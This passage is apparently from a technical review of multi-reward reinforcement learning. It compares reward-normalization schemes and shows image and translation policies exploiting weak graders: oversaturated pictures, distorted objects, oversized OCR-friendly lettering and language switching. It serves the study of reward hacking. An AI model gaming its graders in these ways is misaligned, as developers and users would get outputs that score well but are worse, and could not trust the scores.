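Separate normalization helped with translation because the seriously flawed score also had the larger spread. If instead the reliable reward had a standard deviation of 5 and the flawed one had a standard deviation of 1, the flawed reward's correlation with the advantage would be only about 0.20 in a plain sum. Separate normalization would raise it to 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability.

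Separate normalization also magnifies small differences. If a module's scores differ only by slight random noise, that noise counts as much as the signal from a good module. Pass/fail checks have a related problem. When only one output in a group passes, or only one fails, that output gets a very large advantage. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GDPO often concentrates an update on a few outputs in this way.

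Redundant modules can still have too much influence together. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's correlation with the total, even after separate normalization. For example, suppose two of three modules always agree and the third is independent of them. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the correlation with the advantage is 2/√5, or 0.89, for each of the two that agree, but only 1/√5, or 0.45, for the third. If the two modules share a flaw, adding the second makes that flaw more influential.

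When two rewards oppose each other, training can achieve little. In another of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, one reward came from a model that tends to score longer answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. Plain GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but the training improved very little.

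Comparisons between methods have produced conflicting results. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward with high variance carries a stronger learning signal and should receive more weight. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer correctly within a length limit. Its average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training on a plain sum of the rewards, 42.2% with DVAO and 13.4% with GDPO, although the GDPO-trained model met the length limit 97.8% of the time.

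Giving the two rewards equal influence does not fully explain GDPO's poor result. When Jiang and colleagues normalized the rewards separately but omitted GDPO's final batch-wide step, accuracy was 38.8%. That step, or its interaction with their other settings, may have caused the collapse.

DVAO is also closer to a plain sum than its description suggests. It multiplies each normalized reward by its weight and its standard deviation, which undoes the earlier division by that standard deviation. The result is

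DVAO advantage = (total reward − group mean) / (weighted sum of the standard deviations)

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO, so within a group it ranks outputs exactly as a plain sum does. It mainly makes updates smaller when the rewards disagree. In the translation task, it would still rank the English answer above the Japanese one. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the denominator. In its coding experiments, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three of four model sizes.

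Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, found the opposite ranking in another test of accuracy and length. Average accuracy was 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO, 40.0% after DVAO and 42.6% after GDPO. Their own method reached 49.9%. It normalizes rewards separately, then reduces the weight of any that are close to saturation:

new weight = original weight × (1 − s)^γ

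Here s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls the strength of the reduction. With γ at 0.75 and equal original weights, a reward at 95% of its range gets less than a sixth of the weight of one at 40%. This helps when a low score means the policy has more to learn, but a low score can also mean the module is wrong, and the researchers found their method was sensitive to corrupted rewards.

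A developer could instead weight modules by reliability. *RAR^2* (2026) estimates the reliability of grading criteria by separating stable differences between responses from noise in repeated judgments. This weighting could reduce the influence of an inconsistent judge, but it wouldn't have helped with the readability formula, which gives the same text the same score every time.

### Capping each score

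An earlier approach tried to stop each score from rising past the point where it was useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured the reply's similarity to a reference reply. The other checked whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other text metrics stood in for the true objective.

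When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the true objective rose at first and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak a proxy point. The rewards were correlated, so the best levels for both together differed from the separate peaks. Using the joint levels as limits gave better results than using the separate ones.

Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting model while requiring each average reward to equal its proxy point. To enforce this, training raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its proxy point and lowers the weight when it is above. The weight can become negative, so that further increases in the reward count against the policy. A version that required each reward only to reach its proxy point let the intent score rise above its proxy point and finished slightly worse.

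Both versions outperformed training with a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers allowed ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. The version with exact targets also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low reduced performance.

A cap of this kind would probably have limited Llama's readability hacking, but it applies to the average rather than to each output. If Japanese translations score 0.67 for readability and English answers score 0.99, a policy that writes English a quarter of the time averages 0.75. A cap at 0.75 would permit that mixture, though the policy might find a better way to meet both targets. Finding the right cap also requires some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation by searching for the targets during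 a single run, but the search still needed the outside metric. They tested only two rewards on one task.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and chooses the most conservative proxy point from several runs. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a limitation that Moskovitz and colleagues had noted, which is that their method guaranteed convergence only for the average of the policies and weights over training, not for the final ones.

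Other methods set targets so that no reward is neglected. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses minimum levels instead of caps. In one experiment, it optimised a learned safety score while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.647, and helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 on the training data. *JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target for each reward, raising the reward's weight quickly when it is below target and lowering the weight slowly when it is above. A minimum BLEURT score could have stopped the policy from giving up translation accuracy for readability, provided that it was set above the 0.57 that BLEURT gave to English answers.

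## An object detector and a preference model grading images

In the translation runs, one of the two metrics did score the English answers slightly lower. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately against several image rewards and found a serious fault that those rewards did not reliably penalise.

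### Three rewards and one combination

The first reward was HPS (Human Preference Score), a model trained to predict which images people will prefer. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check whether an image contains what the prompt asks for. The third was ORM, a language model that reads images, fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The researchers trained one policy on each reward and another on HPS and the detector together, for about 3,000 steps.

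Each policy mostly improved on the scores closest to its own reward. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. That run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. These pictures matched their prompts better, but their preference and aesthetic scores fell.

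The combined run was steadier and improved more moderately on both kinds of score. It still favoured gains in HPS, and its pictures still looked saturated and unrealistic. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to score images, the smaller Janus-Pro model (one billion parameters) scored 0.596 for aesthetics after the combined training, close to its 0.612 with HPS alone and well above its 0.440 with the detector alone.

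The detector's coarse scores may explain this bias. In one of the paper's examples, two pictures were generated for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". The detector scores both at 0.9, while HPS scores the clean picture at 0.227 and the distorted one at 0.290. If these two pictures formed a GRPO group and the reward were a plain sum, the distorted picture would get an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1, entirely because of HPS. Across the paper's four example prompts, the detector's scores vary more than those of HPS (0.4 to 1.0, against 0.23 to 0.34). But GRPO only compares pictures generated for the same prompt, and in each example the detector gives both pictures the same score.

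### Distorted objects under every reward

All four training set-ups produced pictures with distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see whether the reward models penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other distorted. For each pair, the researchers gave a reward model one point if it scored the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

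| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ImageReward, another preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward, the researchers' new check | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Accuracy here is one minus the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues measured for their verifiers. HPS and the detector have similar accuracies for different reasons. HPS never gave both pictures in a pair the same score, but its choices were barely better than chance. The detector tied on 143 pairs and scored the clean picture higher in 78% of the other 59, almost as often as the new check did. When the detector ties, it affects training no more than a saturated module does.

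This complicates the claim that a policy exploits the weakest module. HPS was the least accurate of the three training rewards on these pairs, and the combined run favoured it. But distorted objects also appeared when the researchers trained on the detector or ORM without HPS, so replacing HPS with either would not have removed the fault. The first section described a flaw that survives such replacements as evidence of a shared blind spot.

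It is less clear whether the policies exploited this blind spot by distorting objects to earn reward. Janus-Pro may have drawn distorted objects before training and kept doing so because nothing discouraged it. The new check's scores did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs, which shows that training failed to remove distortions but not that it added them. GPT-4o's realism scores for the smaller model rose under every reward, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. The seven-billion-parameter version gives stronger evidence of harm. Its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS and to 0.517 with the detector, but it rose to 0.580 with ORM and to 0.570 with HPS and the detector together. Combining HPS with the detector therefore protected realism more than the saturated pictures suggest.

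### Adding a check for distortion

ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers used about 200 example images and an automatic search to improve the prompt's wording, without retraining the model. The final prompt mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

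They then added this check to each training reward. The last row of the table shows T2I-R1, an existing method that combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o gave all the scores, grading the smaller Janus-Pro on WISE.

| Training reward | Realism before | Realism with check | Aesthetics before | Aesthetics with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
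| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.520 |

Realism rose in every case. Aesthetics fell in the three cases where HPS was part of the reward and rose in the other two. In the larger model, realism again rose in every case, and the combined reward lowered aesthetics the most, from 0.676 to 0.588. The researchers attribute these losses to less exaggerated colour. If so, some of the earlier aesthetics score may have come from oversaturation, which HPS had encouraged and GPT-4o apparently also scored highly.

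The property a new module checks seems to matter more than the number of modules. Adding the detector to HPS raised the smaller model's realism from 0.452 to 0.481, and T2I-R1's four rewards raised it to 0.495. Adding only the distortion check to HPS raised it to 0.576. EvalAlign, another benchmark, scores how faithfully a picture represents real objects. The smaller model scored 0.764 on it before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training with the five original rewards. With the distortion check, the scores ranged from 0.876 to 0.930.

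The check wrongly picked the distorted picture in 39 of the 202 pairs. The researchers tuned its question on similar images, so it may recognise other kinds of distortion less well. GPT-4o, which scores the results, is also a language model that reads images, so it may miss some of the same faults as the check.

### Which preference model failed first

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator against four modules and measured how often each module agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, agreed 60.3% of the time, and HPS agreed 72.9%. Two newer models, ICT for matching text and HP for human preference, reached 87.6% and 88.5%. The training method calculated how changes to the image would alter each score and adjusted the generator directly to raise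 the scores, rather than using GRPO.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared the generator's pictures with examples of the damage that each module typically causes. If it found early signs of damage, the researchers removed the module responsible and went back to an earlier version of the generator. They removed HPS at step 200, when the pictures showed oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600, when textures were blurred and pixelated. The two most accurate modules stayed in use.

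Accuracy therefore distinguished the modules that failed from those that did not, but it did not predict the order in which they failed, because CLIP was less accurate than HPS and failed 400 steps later. HPS seems to have had the most influence. In a comparison run that weighted the four modules equally, 83% of the trained generator's pictures beat the original generator's on HPS, compared with 47% to 52% on the other three modules. Cutting the weights of HPS and CLIP to a quarter of the other two modules' weights lowered the HPS figure only to 80%.

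HPS probably had this influence because it was easy to raise and its scores varied enough to affect the sum. Training on HPS alone produced a win rate of 88%, compared with 53% for CLIP alone and 57% for ICT alone. HP was just as easy to raise on its own (90%), but its scores for a given prompt typically varied by less than 0.001, about a tenth of the variation in HPS, so it counted for little in an equally weighted sum.

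It is less certain that HPS caused the first failure than this account suggests. The paper lists scores for one prompt on which human experts saw damage from HPS beginning at step 200. Between steps 100 and 500, the average HPS score on that prompt fell from 0.256 to 0.224, while ICT rose from 0.784 to 0.866. A policy successfully exploiting HPS should have raised that score. The attribution to HPS depends mainly on how the damaged pictures looked.

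### A detector reward that taught a real skill

Training against a detector can also produce large, real improvements. Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO to generators that turn random noise into a picture in steps. Its best-known reward comes from GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts such as "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella". GenEval uses a small composite grader in which an object detector finds and counts the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a geometric rule checks their positions by comparing the boxes around them.

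In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined what Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, had learned from this reward. They used GenEval prompts that had not appeared in training and generated 32 images for each. An image counted as correct only if it met every requirement and contained exactly the right number of objects. The share of correct images rose from 51% to 91% overall, and from 16% to 94% for prompts about spatial relations.

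For most skills, training made the generator more reliable at things it could already do. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the best of four to ten pictures from the untrained generator would have matched one picture from the trained generator. For spatial relations, however, the untrained generator produced a correct picture for only 89% of prompts, even with 128 attempts at each. It failed all of its first 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 spatial prompts, and the trained generator succeeded on those 31 prompts 93% of the time.

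The generator improved at both drawing the objects and arranging them. Before training, it drew each object exactly once in 40% of its pictures and arranged them correctly in 39% of those. After training, the figures were 96% and 98%. For "a dog right of a tie", the untrained generator usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures, but the dog was never to the right of the tie.

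The reward could have let the policy stop before it learned to arrange objects. It averages partial credits, and an object requested c times and detected ĉ times earns

credit = 1 − |c − ĉ| / c

A satisfied spatial relation earns 1. When the relation fails, the released code records both a 0 and a 1, so a picture with the right objects in the wrong places scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.75. About 24% of the generator's relation pictures scored 0.75 before training, and 1.6% did after. The policy did not get stuck at this score, because a correctly arranged picture still scored higher than the others in its group.

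If no picture in a group is correctly arranged, GRPO can teach the policy to draw both objects but not where to put them. Zhang and Liu argue that the policy solved the 31 hardest prompts by learning from its successes on others, which was possible because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Shared parameters also spread a wrong answer across many problems in the multiplication runs of Li, Pandey and Chen. Zhang and Liu did not measure the transfer between prompts directly. In a smaller training run of their own, the generator improved first on never-solved prompts whose objects had both appeared in training, and more slowly on those with at least one object that had not.

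Their figures all come from the detector that supplied the reward, so a policy that had only learned to satisfy the detector might also have scored well. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) asked people to judge pictures from the same trained generator on new prompts, and their judgments showed that the spatial skill was real. For 79 prompts about position, people judged a single picture from the trained generator correct 92% of the time. When they looked through up to eight pictures from the untrained generator, they found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts.

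The human labels also showed that a detector can exaggerate the benefit of training. Bhatnagar used a different detector from the one in the reward but checked colours the same way. Among pictures that people considered correct, this automatic judge accepted 89.7% of those from the trained generator and 78.9% of those from the untrained generator, whose pictures another model had selected as the best of 16. The trained generator's lead over these selected pictures was 10.8 percentage points according to the judge and 5.5 according to people. Most of the uneven treatment occurred on prompts about colour, and replacing the colour classifier did not remove it.

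### The purple bear

GenEval's detector has separate labels for "bear" and "teddy bear". When Zhang and Liu asked the untrained generator for "a purple bear", all 32 pictures showed a purple toy. The detector labelled the toys teddy bears, so every picture failed. They would all have passed if Zhang and Liu had asked for a teddy bear.

The released Flow-GRPO generator, trained with a KL penalty, still drew toys and failed all 32 times. A version trained without the penalty drew a purple animal and passed every time. The same thing happened with "a brown orange". The untrained generator and the one trained with the penalty drew orange-coloured fruit and never passed, while the version trained without the penalty drew a dried brown slice and passed 31 times.

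The bear is not a clear case of reward hacking, because a purple animal is at least as good an answer as a toy. The policy adapted to a distinction that was in the detector's labels but not in the prompt. Similarly, the arithmetic model switched to Chinese when its verifier rejected answers in English.

Removing the penalty also caused damage that the reward did not measure. Every picture took on the same pale background, and different starting noise led to nearly identical compositions. Some prompts that had improved with the penalty became worse than before training:

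| Prompt | Untrained | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple bear | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| A white sandwich | 9 of 32 | 27 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| A cow and a horse | 9 of 32 | 30 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

These changes barely showed in the total GenEval score. The generator trained without the penalty made pale, repetitive pictures but scored slightly higher, at 92% correct against 91% for the one trained with it. Their success rates differed by more than ten percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts.

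The penalty reduced this side effect, but the average difference between pictures for the same prompt still fell by about a third. For spatial relations, the trained generator tended to place two separate objects on a plain background in nearly the same layout every time. Hong and colleagues saw similarly simple scenes when they trained on Grounding DINO. In both studies, the detector rewarded the generator for showing the requested objects clearly, but not for keeping the rest of the picture varied or realistic.

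### A detector that fell behind the pictures

A detector can also become less accurate even when nobody trains against it, because image generators change. GenEval's detector learned from ordinary photographs, and when the benchmark appeared in 2023, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of generated images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators and 23,226 human judgements, using the majority verdict of three people for each image.

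| Image generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The automatic scores were within about three percentage points of the human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. The grader now rejects many correct pictures. It would probably reject one of a suitcase under a table, for instance, because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much for its position rule. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to guide image generators as they draw, reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 (83.7%) met the prompt. That audit covered only rejected pictures, so it gives no information about wrong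 ones that GenEval accepted.

These false rejections favour generators trained on GenEval's own reward. Flow-GRPO's published score is 95%, almost 20 points above Gemini's. But people accepted 93.1% of Gemini's pictures, so even a perfect generator could lead Gemini by at most 6.9 points in human judgement. At least 12 points of the reported lead must therefore come from errors in the automatic scores. Training could produce such a lead if, for example, the grader rejects overlapping objects. A policy trained against that grader would be rewarded for drawing objects far apart, while other generators would get no such training.

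Kamath and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, counts and relations. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model to answer one question about each element and records the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The image's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which penalises a single failure more than an ordinary average does. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.63 and a geometric mean of 0.52.

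The geometric mean agreed with people better than the ordinary average did (AUROC 0.945 compared with 0.930). Asking one question about the whole prompt gave 0.924. On the new benchmark, people judged that the best generator got 85.3% of the individual elements right, but every element right in only 35.8% of its pictures.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model did not by itself stop the drift. Kamath and colleagues tried three such models, released between August 2024 and September 2025, asking each a single question about the whole prompt. Each model agreed well with people on pictures from generators older than itself, but less well on pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA, which asks about each element of the prompt separately, reduced the decline. These comparisons used finished generators, so they do not show whether Soft-TIFA would remain accurate if a policy were trained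 against it.

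## Text readers (OCR) as graders and as targets of attack

Image generators often garble the words on signs, labels and posters. An object detector doesn't catch these errors because it can find a sign without reading it, so developers add a text reader (an OCR program) to the reward. Training on the text reader's score improves spelling, but in several experiments the generator also learned to draw larger, straighter letters and leave out much of the surrounding scene. The text reader usually read these letters correctly, so the generator was not exploiting reading errors.

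### From a picture to a score

The text reader first turns the picture into a string of characters. The grader then computes the edit distance between that string and the requested text, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A common reward is

reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the requested text

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that reads "bread". If the text reader returns "broad", one letter is wrong, so the reward is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. If it returns "red", two letters are missing and the reward is 0.6. If it finds no text, the edit distance is 5 and the reward is 0. This partial credit helps GRPO because misspelled signs in the same group can still receive different rewards.

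The formula uses the text the program returned, which may differ from what the picture shows. A correctly painted "bread" that the program misreads as "broad" also earns 0.8. The reward therefore depends on how well the program can read the word, even when the spelling is perfect.

Some rewards make this dependence explicit. The reward in *VAR RL Done Right* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each requested word that the text reader finds exactly, plus credit for the similarity between each requested word and its closest match. It multiplies both by the text reader's confidence in its reading, then subtracts a penalty for missing or surplus characters. A single word that is read correctly therefore scores twice the confidence. If the requested word is "bread", ornate script read correctly with confidence 0.6 scores 1.2, and plain capitals read correctly with confidence 0.95 score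 1.9. If the text reader finds "broad" instead, with confidence 0.95, the score is below 0.76.

Sun and colleagues used this reward to train a seven-billion-parameter generator with a modified form of GRPO. Its word accuracy on a text-drawing benchmark rose from 55.4% to 78.4%. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, rose slightly from 0.807 to 0.822. That is only weak evidence that the rest of each scene stayed intact, because CLIP also responds to words written in a picture.

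### Larger letters and emptier scenes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, to draw requested text, using Flow-GRPO and their own method, GDRO. As the Flow-GRPO run continued, the text grew larger and turned to face the viewer while other details disappeared. One prompt called for a map, and the trained generator produced a giant banner with none of the map's features.

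The researchers then showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures. Each set had one picture from the untrained generator, one from GDRO and one from each of two stages of the Flow-GRPO run. People chose a winner for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie between the three trained versions.

| Generator | OCR score | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
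| Untrained | 0.58 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

The OCR score rose from 0.87 to 0.95 between the two Flow-GRPO stages, but in more than four fifths of the votes on text accuracy (first column), people saw no winner among the trained versions. Most of the extra reward probably came from making correct text easier for the OCR program to read.

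The other two columns, match to the prompt and quality, are harder to interpret because both stages of the Flow-GRPO run drew large text and so probably split the votes of people who did not mind it. Together, the two stages won 26.42% of the votes for match to the prompt, about the same as the untrained generator, and 25.95% for quality, clearly below the untrained generator's 33.10%. Comparing the earlier Flow-GRPO stage with GDRO avoids part of this problem, because the two had the same OCR score. GDRO won about twice as many votes as that stage on both measures.

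UnifiedReward, a model that scores pictures from 1 to 5, detected only some of the damage. For match to the prompt, it rated the earlier Flow-GRPO stage slightly higher than the untrained generator (3.29 against 3.26), while people preferred the untrained one. Its style score fell from 3.26 for the untrained generator to 3.18 at the earlier stage and 3.05 at the later one. Wang and colleagues combined these ratings with the OCR score into a corrected score, which fell from 0.548 to 0.481 between the two stages. That drop would have given a developer reason to stop earlier. But the later stage still had a higher corrected score than the untrained generator (0.449), even though people preferred the untrained pictures for both match and quality.

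GDRO trains on a fixed set of 16 images per prompt, which the untrained generator draws in advance. This probably limits how large the text grows, since the policy is never rewarded for the even larger letters it could draw later in training. The incentive to enlarge the text remains, however. When the researchers halved the setting that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the OCR score quickly approached 0.85 and the corrected score dropped.

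The same problem appeared with another generator. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on an OCR reward. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but human evaluators rated the trained model's pictures lower for aesthetics and quality than the original model's.

### Correct text that scores badly

One picture from the GDRO run contained text that people could read correctly, but the letters were so slanted that the text reader gave it a score of only 0.50. If a GRPO group consisted of this picture and one with a giant upright sign that scored 1.0, the giant sign would get an advantage of +1 and the slanted text −1, so training would reinforce the worse picture.

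An OCR grader makes a false rejection when it marks correct text as wrong. False rejections did little harm to the arithmetic policy of Egashira and colleagues, which could switch from English to Chinese because only the number mattered. In a picture, how the lettering looks is part of what the prompt asks for, so a policy that avoids small, slanted or decorative lettering to escape false rejections gives up designs that people may want.

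False rejections explain why large, upright text earns more reward, but not why the scenery disappears. The text reader scores only the text, so replacing a map with a banner doesn't reduce the reward, and it leaves more room for the letters. If every module checks only the lettering, a missing map is what the first section calls a shared blind spot. A second OCR engine, like the one in X-Omni's grader, would probably not help by itself, because it would also read the banner correctly.

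A developer who measured only how often the text reader accepts misspelled words would miss both problems. Even if the text reader never accepted a misspelled word, the policy would still gain by drawing giant letters.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, describe the second problem as a difference between two kinds of reward. An OCR reward measures only whether the text is correct, while a preference model such as PickScore scores the whole image. Training can therefore push pictures far from anything the original generator would have produced without lowering the OCR score. They add that the same drift can happen with a preference model but is harder to notice because the pictures still look good.

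They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without GRPO, on pairs of pictures in which one had the better OCR result, then measured scores they had not used to choose the pairs. HPSv3 is a newer version of the human preference model in the previous section.

| Training on OCR pairs | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
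| Imitating the better picture only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO, the researchers' method | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO moves the policy towards the better picture in each pair and away from the worse one. At the generator's usual guidance setting, which controls how strongly it follows the prompt, this damaged both outside measures. Training the policy only to imitate the better pictures raised all three scores, but its OCR score of 0.74 was only slightly above FlowDPO's 0.70 and well below ThermoDPO's 0.87. Han and colleagues blame the push away from the worse picture, because a picture can differ from a bad one in many ways and still not be good. ThermoDPO keeps that push but adds a term that holds the policy close to the better picture.

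The size of the damage depends on the baseline. At a lower guidance setting, FlowDPO reached an OCR score of 0.93 and an HPSv3 score of 7.18, which is below the untrained generator's 8.68 at the usual setting but above its 5.38 at the same lower setting. The automatic scores can also understate the damage. Judging by them, the KL penalty seems to have prevented almost all of it, but the researchers still saw a noticeable loss of quality in the pictures made with the penalty.

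### Grading size, position and the rest of the scene

One repair is to make the text score depend on layout. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, describes a model that edits existing pictures. The team warns that rewards based on edit distance alone encourage oversized characters that blend poorly with the image. Its reward keeps the edit-distance term and adds a second term, which compares the position and size of each character with a reference. Each matched character contributes

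e^(−distance from the reference position) × e^(−penalty for being too large)

A letter in exactly the right place but with a size penalty of 1 keeps about 37% of its layout credit. A gate turns on the layout term only when the text is mostly correct, so the policy can't earn layout credit for well-placed text that is mostly wrong.

The finished model scored 0.983 for text accuracy on the team's own editing benchmark, and a vision-language judge gave it 9.51 out of 10 for how well the new text fitted the picture. The best earlier open model on that measure, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, scored 0.969 and 9.27, but the two systems differ in much besides the reward. The team also says the layout terms greatly reduce malformed text. The method needs a reference for where the letters should go, which is easier to supply when editing a picture than when generating one from a short prompt.

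Mao and colleagues instead graded the whole picture against an example. For each prompt, they used another generator, Qwen-Image, to draw eight reference pictures, and trained on

reward = λ × OCR score + (1 − λ) × similarity to a reference picture

where λ sets the balance and CLIP measures the similarity. A banner that replaces a map now loses reward if it looks unlike the reference. The policy reached the same OCR accuracy as plain Flow-GRPO, 0.91, and expert evaluators preferred its pictures for aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons between the two. The repair was not complete. The researchers still saw a slight loss of aesthetics compared with the untrained model.

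Two alternatives worked less well in the paper's tests. A KL penalty held OCR accuracy to 0.80 and gave worse-looking pictures. With PickScore added to the OCR reward, OCR accuracy was 0.91, but PickScore was 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's 21.70. Training on PickScore alone had raised it to 22.82. The OCR score may have dominated the combined reward, as the readability metric did in the translation runs, although the paper does not report how much each score varied.

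A larger mixture of rewards can succeed. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three learned scores, CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS, and later added an OCR score for text and GenEval for objects. The table compares the resulting generator with one trained with Flow-GRPO on OCR alone. Neither generator was trained on the measures in the last two columns.

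| Generator | OCR | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with guidance | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR only | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

The five-reward generator lost almost no text accuracy and improved on everything else. Its training algorithm also differed, so the extra rewards may not fully explain these results.

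The middle row seems to contradict the other studies, since training on OCR alone barely changed the preference scores. The choice of prompts probably explains much of this. Zheng and colleagues measured text accuracy on prompts that ask for text, but preference scores on DrawBench, a general collection of prompts. If a generator draws giant letters only when the prompt asks for words, its DrawBench scores could barely drop. To detect this kind of damage, a held-out judge needs to score the kind of output that training rewarded.

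Like the distortion check in the previous section, these repairs add a penalty for something the original grader ignored. None of them depends on reading letters more accurately. A more accurate text reader could fix the slanted-text error and so reduce the incentive to straighten words, but it would still give a bare banner full marks.

### Deliberate attacks on text readers

Security research usually aims instead to make a text reader return words that the picture does not contain. In 2018, Song and Shmatikov showed that small changes to images of printed text could make Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, replace chosen words with their opposites, while people still read the original words. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker could inspect the model and calculate how changing each pixel would affect its output.

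The behaviour that emerged from OCR rewards differs from this attack in almost every respect:

| | Attack on Tesseract | Policies trained on OCR rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What a person reads | The original words | The requested words |
| What the program returns | Words the attacker chose | The requested words |
| Change to the picture | Small and easy to overlook | Large and obvious |
| Information available | The effect of each pixel | A score for each finished picture |
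| What the grader gets wrong | The text | The value of the whole picture |

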